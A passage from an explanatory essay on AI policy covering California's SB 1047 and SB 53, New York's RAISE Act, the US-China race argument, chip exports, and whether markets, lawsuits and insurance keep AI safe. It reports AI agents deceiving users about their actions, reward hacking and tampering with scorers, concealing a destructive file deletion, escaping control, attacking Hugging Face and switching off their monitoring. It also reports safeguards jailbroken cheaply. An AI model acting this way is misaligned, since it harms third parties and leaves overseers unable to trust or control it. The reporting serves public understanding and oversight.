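Midha's argument about the future was stronger. He pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number of calculations that only the largest companies can afford today may be within a small company's reach in a few years. This was a good objection to the May version, but the $100 million minimum addressed it, since regulators could not lower that figure and it would rise with inflation. Lee thought the minimum might even make the bill ineffective, because companies were learning to get more out of each dollar and might build dangerous models for less than $100 million.

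Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, for example if a court ordered a developer to withdraw a model that they relied on.

### Wiener's own mistakes

Wiener overstated his case too. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Three weeks later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of an assembly committee that the same bill would let the state seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Brookings agrees with Anthropic. The final version limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the harm did not have to be a catastrophe, and a court could still issue an order before any harm had occurred.

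He had better support for his claim that people could already sue a developer whose model harmed them. But the bill added to existing law without replacing any of it, so a16z was right that the companies covered by the bill would face new liability.

Y Combinator had also predicted that companies would leave California because those based elsewhere would escape the bill's burden. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state and compared it to California's privacy law. That law expressly covers companies that do business in California, but SB 1047 had no such clause, as a16z pointed out, and the final text still lacked one. The courts would therefore have had to decide how far the bill reached. Even so, a company that wanted Californian customers could hardly have counted on avoiding the bill by moving to Texas.

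### Anthropic's half-support

Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify than the other companies'. In June 2024 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that SB 1047 came too early. In July the company wrote that it did not support the bill as written, but would if Wiener made a long list of changes.

Anthropic mainly asked that the state not enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but could decide what it contained. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials who prescribed them would probably choose the wrong ones. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months writing such a plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

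Wiener agreed to much of this. He limited the penalties, dropped the new regulator and the perjury clause, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and still required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom on Anthropic's behalf that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this.

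Brookings considers the limit on penalties the most important amendment and says it significantly reduced the bill's protection. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe from AI, had thus helped to weaken the main bill meant to prevent it. Its leaked federal draft two years later fits the same pattern. However, Anthropic was the only large developer to object by proposing detailed new wording and then move towards support when some of it was adopted.

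OpenAI sent a contrasting letter the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it thought Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models. It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and that federal agencies have the experts. It also warned that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

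The argument for federal expertise is sound but incomplete. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, and Congress had not created one. In his letter, Amodei accepted that the federal government might be best placed to handle these risks but said he did not expect Congress to act in time.

### Newsom's veto

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the lobbying as intense. How much the lobbying influenced the governor is unknown, but his veto message shows which arguments he was willing to adopt in public.

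Newsom (2024) objected mainly to selecting models for regulation by their cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he worried that the law could curtail innovation.

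Two of these points closely resemble a16z's. Midha had called the computing threshold "completely flawed" and wanted the law to target misuse instead of models. But Newsom's argument that small models can be dangerous too implies that the law should cover more companies, including some of the start-ups that a16z wanted to protect.

His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the same general-purpose model can summarise an email for one customer and advise another on making a pathogen. A developer therefore has to test what the model can do before anyone knows how customers will use it.

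Newsom did not mention the most dramatic claims in his message, which were about prison, open-source software, China and companies fleeing the state. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

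### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to fit their findings. The bill passed the state senate 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown rule, the annual audit and the special penalties for harm. Companies got 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. The law also kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and added a revenue test for the heaviest duties. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 evidently did not stop him from signing a bill with the same threshold once the duties were lighter.

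Anthropic backed the bill, but large business and technology groups opposed it, according to KQED. After the signing, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, acknowledged that the law took some account of start-ups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. By then the exemption for small companies was no longer the main issue, and the firm objected mainly because it believes the law should regulate only how AI is used.

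In his 2024 letter, Amodei made a good criticism of laws like SB 53, which his company later endorsed. He wrote that if the state required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little beyond public disapproval, so he also wanted liability or some other hard incentive. SB 53 does penalize a company that breaks its own plan, but a company can write a plan so vague that it is difficult to break.

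A dispute about this arose within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's published plan therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, so a company that writes its own safety rules can apparently benefit when they are unclear.

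### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology investors and trade groups opposed it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had reservations, partly about its effect on smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

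| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
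| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days for most | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $1 million |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that New York had already opened registration for the companies the law covers. The maximum fine for a first violation is tiny for companies of this size, so the law depends less on that fine than on what outsiders can learn from the published plans and incident reports.

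Illinois has since adopted one of the provisions California gave up. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, two years after SB 1047 would have required them in California.

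## Would rules or a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Newsom's veto message left out a warning that opponents of AI laws often give, which is that American safety rules help China. The full argument is short:

- The country with the best AI will have the strongest economy and the strongest armed forces.
- China is close behind the United States and will not slow down.
- Therefore anything that slows American companies moves the lead towards a dictatorship.

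Even someone who fears a catastrophe can accept this, because a dangerous system is no safer for being built in China.

### The same premises, different conclusions

Andreessen gave the classic version of this argument at the end of his 2023 essay. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves "global AI dominance" and the West does not, because China's rulers see AI as a way to control their population. He took his strategy from Ronald Reagan's view of the Cold War, "We win, they lose", and concluded that American companies should build AI as fast as they can.

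Sacks made this argument government policy in July 2025, when he and two other officials signed America's AI Action Plan. The plan begins with the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". He has also used the rivalry with China to argue for one national AI law instead of many state laws. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the president making a similar claim, that "whoever wins with AI wins".

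Zuckerberg applied the argument to open models, writing in 2024 that closing American models would only hurt the US and its allies, because China is good at espionage and would get the models anyway. In The Washington Post that year, Altman described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. OpenAI cited the contest in March 2025 when it asked the White House to preserve fair use protection under copyright law for AI training. It said the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American developers lost that protection.

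Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", and blamed Western cynicism and the growing number of state AI rules. He soon softened the claim, saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

Amodei writes that "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as a reason for rejecting a pause. He would instead keep advanced chips from China and use some of the resulting lead for safety. He expects that coordinated pacing could provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

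### What is a lead of a few months worth?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from a new technology mainly by spreading it through their whole economy, and less by inventing it first. If AI follows this pattern, a country loses little power by getting a new model three months later.

A few months would decide the race if AI began improving itself too quickly for anyone to catch the leader. But Sacks said in August 2025 that this rapid takeoff was not happening, and it is also when people would be most likely to lose control of AI. So anyone who says that a short delay would lose the race has to accept much of what safety advocates fear.

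The American lead in models seems to be a matter of months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Chinese companies may have kept up partly by copying. In February, Anthropic accused three of them, including Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

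The American lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site is one of China's largest, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total computing power, and Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. Still, a gap of this size would be hard to close in a few months.

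### China has rules too

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This requirement is closer to licensing than anything in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services, and in the following years Chinese companies stayed within months of the frontier. A country can evidently require official clearance for AI products and still compete.

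But these rules are mostly about political control of information and exempt models that companies don't offer to the public, so they are poor evidence that China would accept limits on how fast its companies develop AI.

Chinese officials say they want to discuss such limits. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that a month later Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Chinese offers to talk may not mean much, though, because the country that is behind gains when the leader slows down.

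Some Chinese commentators are also suspicious of American motives. Before the September summit, they said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, according to Asia Times (2026).

### How much time would each rule cost?

A transparency law would barely reduce the American lead, and some safety rules would help protect it. SB 1047, for example, would have made developers guard their models against theft. If Andreessen is right that China already steals American AI research, companies that speed up without better security also help China move faster.

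Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one would cause a longer delay. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week delay in starting to train its next model adds only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

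These figures are medians from a computer model and have wide uncertainty. Those for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, wants a far longer slowdown, so he has some reason to present modest measures as weak. By these figures, the longer wait could use up 50% to 70% of a seven-month lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would have to wait for them too.

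A six-month pause by the US alone would use up nearly all of its lead over China, so the China argument is strongest against a pause. Lifland would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to convince China that the US is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would restart as slowly as the US could without losing. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, and he agrees with the accelerationists that the US lead is too short for it to slow down alone for that long.

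### Selling chips to a rival

The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the H200, though not Nvidia's best chip, was almost six times as powerful as the best chip China could legally buy before.

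Huang called the export controls a failure. He argues that China will build AI anyway. If its companies can't buy from Nvidia, he says, they will buy from Huawei, which can then afford to improve its chips and sell them around the world. He would rather have Chinese developers depend on American hardware and software.

Amodei thinks chips are the one thing China badly lacks, so every shipment helps it catch up. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

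The evidence since then is mixed. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while trying to build their own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him calling China "probably many years behind" in chips. The weak orders support Huang's warning that controls would push China to make its own chips. But they also count against his remedy of letting Nvidia sell there, because China kept building its own industry after sales were allowed again.

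TechNode reported in December that the Chinese developer DeepSeek says it already serves substantial live traffic for one of its models on Huawei's newest chips. So China can replace some American chips, though Epoch AI's comparison suggests it can't yet make enough replacements.

Huang warns that American rules could help China win, yet he wants to sell China chips that would speed up its AI development. These views are consistent if winning means that the world runs on American technology, whoever has the best model, and if AI isn't very dangerous. Huang believes both of these things, and Nvidia profits from both. He has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion.

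Amodei's views are more consistent, since American companies have more time to spend on safety if China is short of chips. His views also benefit Anthropic commercially, because cheap Chinese models compete with Claude and chips not sold to China are available to American buyers. But Amodei says that refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies has cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars. Nvidia had also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic two months before he attacked its sales to China at Davos.

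The last step of his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, is a weak point because a policy of keeping China behind gives Chinese leaders little reason to trust an American offer. But the policy also means American negotiators could offer chips in return for inspections.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a spy. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The scandal has no bearing on whether his argument about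 chips is right. Four days after he left, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, extending them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

### When both countries can lose

The race argument depends on the winner being able to use the AI it builds. If the winner can't control its system, it gains nothing by coming first, and the loser suffers too.

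Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the US has a 90% chance of finishing first if it races and a 70% chance if it slows down. Suppose also that a developer that hurries has a 20% chance of losing control of its system, that a careful one has a 5% chance, and that China hurries whatever the US does.

| Outcome | The US races | The US paces itself |
|---|---|---|
| The US is first and in control | 72% | 66.5% |
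| China is first and in control | 8% | 24% |
| Nobody is in control | 20% | 9.5% |

Pacing triples the chance of a Chinese victory and halves the chance that nobody is in control. With these numbers, pacing is the better choice if losing control would be more than about one and a half times as bad as a Chinese victory. For someone who puts the risk of losing control near zero, racing is the better choice. The China argument therefore depends on whether AI is dangerous and can't replace the debate over that question.

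If China were careful as well, the chance of losing control would fall to 5% whichever country came first. That is the case for an agreement, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors visited the sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles.

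AI would be easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because a large data centre is hard to hide. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model in training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of what it had trained. But a rule like Amodei's waiting period governs what a company does with a finished model on its own computers, which satellite images would not show. To check compliance, China and the US would both have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

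### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. Their talks on AI began with a presidential meeting in November 2023, and the first formal round followed in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to talk again.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September. The seventh item sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two sides also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

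The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "Super Intelligence". Neither text limits what anyone may build.

Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says the public documents do not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents warrant an alert or what should follow one. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

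That danger is now plausible. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered it. A phone call from the US government could help them decide correctly and would not reduce the US lead.

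When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that is not in China's September text either.

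## Are market pressure and lawsuits enough to keep AI safe?

Besides competition with China, executives cite market pressure and lawsuits as reasons to do without new AI laws. In September 2026, Huang and Zuckerberg both argued that companies have to make AI safe anyway, because unsafe products lose customers and get companies sued.

### The case for leaving safety to the companies

Huang, then head of Nvidia, spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Amodei had just defended a slowdown on the same stage. Huang rejected both new laws and new regulations, Stanciuc reports in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). He said a company that isn't confident its product is safe should not release it, according to 3DMGame's *黄仁勋称AI行业并不需要新法律 市场力量将推动安全性* (2026). Later that month he went further, according to a TechSpot headline: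 *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026).

Zuckerberg (2026) made a similar argument on X the same day as Huang's speech. He argued that people won't want agents that ignore what they ask for, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". A lab whose model causes harm can also expect to pay for it. Sacks had already told the labs that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He later said that safety was the developers' job and that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

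There are good reasons to hold this view. A developer knows its own model better than any official and can act on a bad test result the same day, whereas California took a year to replace the bill that Newsom vetoed. Companies have also held products back when no law required it. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its AI agent Muse by several months to work on safety and security, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

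OpenAI provided a better example on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also covers the decision.

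Customers would dislike both faults, so the decision fits Zuckerberg's theory well, as does what followed. By 17 November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It cheated in only 0.8% of runs in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December.

But OpenAI faced pressure from more than its customers that September. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, several states were suing it, and Congress was considering a safety bill. Nobody outside the company can say how much each pressure contributed to the cancellation. Zeff calls the cancellation rare, which might count against the theory, although faults that companies fix before announcing a launch date don't make headlines.

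### When the victim is not a customer

Car buyers have a reason to pay for better brakes, because they could die in an unsafe car, but much less reason to pay for a cleaner exhaust, because other people breathe most of the fumes. The buyer and the seller can both be happy with a product that harms somebody else. Economists call this kind of harm, which the price doesn't reflect, an externality.

One of Gray Swan's test cases shows how this can happen with an AI agent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a cache of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The agent did roughly what its user had asked, and the other team bore the loss, so Zuckerberg's point about agents that don't do what people ask, though true, doesn't cover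 this case.

Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it in July. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so no buyer could have punished OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere. Huang's advice to hold back an unsafe product doesn't help when an experiment causes the damage. His remark about shutting down does cover experiments, but without a law, only the laboratory can decide that it has lost control.

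Some customers prefer an unsafe product because they want to use it for a crime. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A criminal needs only one weak model, so two careful companies do very little to protect the public if the other two are less careful.

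Honest customers can't easily see what they are buying, which makes it hard for them to reward honest models. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Public test results would help, and publishing them doesn't require a law, so the market's defenders have a reasonable answer here.

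Lawsuits can also address harm to people who aren't customers. If those people can sue, the company has to count the harm among its costs. Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends more on liability than on pressure from customers.

### When the damage is worth more than the company

Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only $2 billion, because victims can't collect the rest once it is bankrupt. Its own expected loss is therefore 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $500 million in expected harm.

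The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It is common. PG&E, California's largest utility, for example, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because it faced an estimated $30 billion in claims over wildfires its equipment had helped start. It later settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares.

The problem is smallest for the leading developers, which are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They should take the threat of a $50 billion judgment seriously, though their shares would probably be worth much less right after a catastrophe. But no company could pay for the worst harms, and nobody could sue after human extinction. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that covid-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, and no court could collect that much from anyone who helped cause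 the next pandemic.

The best argument Andreessen's firm has against safety rules is that small companies can't afford them, but lawsuits deter small companies least. Exempting these companies from regulation and relying on liability instead makes sense only as long as they don't build anything that could do damage on this scale.

### What insurance changes

Insurance can fix much of this problem, but only under certain conditions. The table uses the same 1% risk of $50 billion in harm and a safeguard that costs $100 million and eliminates the risk. It leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

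| Company | Expected cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $2 billion, no insurance | $20 million | $100 million | No |
| Worth $500 billion, no insurance | $500 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Worth $2 billion, fully insured; the insurer checks for the safeguard | $500 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Worth $2 billion, fully insured; the insurer can't tell | $500 million | $600 million | No |

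For insurance to encourage safety, insurers have to be able to recognise a careful company and charge it less. They have done this before. In 1894 fire insurers began paying for the tests of electrical equipment that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on American appliances. But those insurers had many small fires to learn from, whereas nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

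Insurers seem wary of covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude these risks from their policies. A month earlier, it had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for such risks, though one of its sources thought the actual amount was lower. $300 million is 0.6% of the $50 billion in the example.

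The company also has to buy the insurance, and the $2 billion company has no financial reason to, because it would pay $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Governments solve this by making insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must each buy private cover, and after a large accident they must all contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The act also limits what they owe beyond that. So liability can work for large risks, but only with a new law, and Huang says none is needed.

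The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in a 2024 paper. Courts would award punitive damages after small accidents in which the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to insure, so that the developer would pay for the risk while it still had money. The attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, is the sort of case he had in mind. But the award would probably be modest, because the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm.

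### The same incentives, very different care

If customers and courts pushed every company towards safety, the companies' models would probably behave about equally well. Gray Swan has tested this for one kind of misbehaviour, a form of cheating it calls reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or ignore a restriction to reach its goal. Faisal explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table gives results from Gray Swan's tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

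| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia (Huang's company), Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Nvidia sells chips to laboratories whose agents cheat far less than its own models.

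Lack of money can't explain the gap, since Google is one of the richest companies in the world. Its three models range from 8% to nearly 63%, although Google faces the same customers and courts with all of them. An optimist could reply that Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and Google's newer models are better, as competition should make them, and that buyers have had these figures only since December. If Grok and the others improve quickly now that anybody can compare them, Zuckerberg's argument will look stronger.

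The results cover only ordinary office and programming tasks, and they don't measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but it also sells AI security, so it benefits when buyers are worried. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in the firm during the fight over SB 1047. Still, FAR.AI found a similar spread with a different test four months earlier. It also drew up a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use, so the companies with weak safeguards could have copied their rivals but had not.

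### Do they accept liability when somebody proposes it?

AI companies have generally objected to laws that make suing easier, even though an executive who says lawsuits keep his company careful should not object to them.

Meta opposed SB 1047 and the new liability it would have created. In the lawsuits over Instagram's effect on teenagers, it argued that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred many of the claims. Meta was entitled to use that defence, but Zuckerberg can't consistently call liability a strong incentive while relying on his lawyers to remove it.

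Sacks has a similar difficulty. The White House published a framework for a national AI law in March 2026, while he was still advising it on AI. The framework asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. This fits a16z's maxim of regulating use instead of development, but the person who misuses a model may have no money to compensate the victims.

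OpenAI, which doesn't claim that liability is enough, went further that spring. Wired reported in April that it was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For careless mistakes on that scale, the bill would protect even the largest company more than the $2 billion company in the example, which could still lose everything it has. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. This fits its position on SB 1047 in 2024, when it preferred liability after a catastrophe to safety standards enforced in advance.

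The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. Industry groups opposed it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products, which covers software, including AI, is still due to apply from 9 December 2026.

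Huang has less at stake here than the others, because someone harmed by an AI system would normally sue the company that built or ran it, and only rarely the chipmaker.

### California against OpenAI

The best test of existing law began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

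No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's published reports, both detailed technical ones and independent ones, and to its stronger safeguards.

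In one way the suit supports Huang, because Bonta didn't need an AI law to bring it. He relies on California's ban on unfair and unlawful business practices and its old public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community, such as pollution. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, with claims including negligence and strict liability, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. In his complaint, Bonta also makes a legal version of the economists' objection, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments.

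California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe $200,000. A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and to change them. The demand for changes may matter most, but a judge who granted it would in effect be writing safety rules for one company, and the other laboratories could carry on as before.

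Lawsuits also depend on information that the defendant holds. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public material and redacted messages. He also uses the company's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off their monitoring, as Boone notes. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. American aviation has a partial remedy, because Congress barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. AI companies would need a new law to get similar protection.

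## Why do some heads of AI companies ask for regulation and a slower pace?

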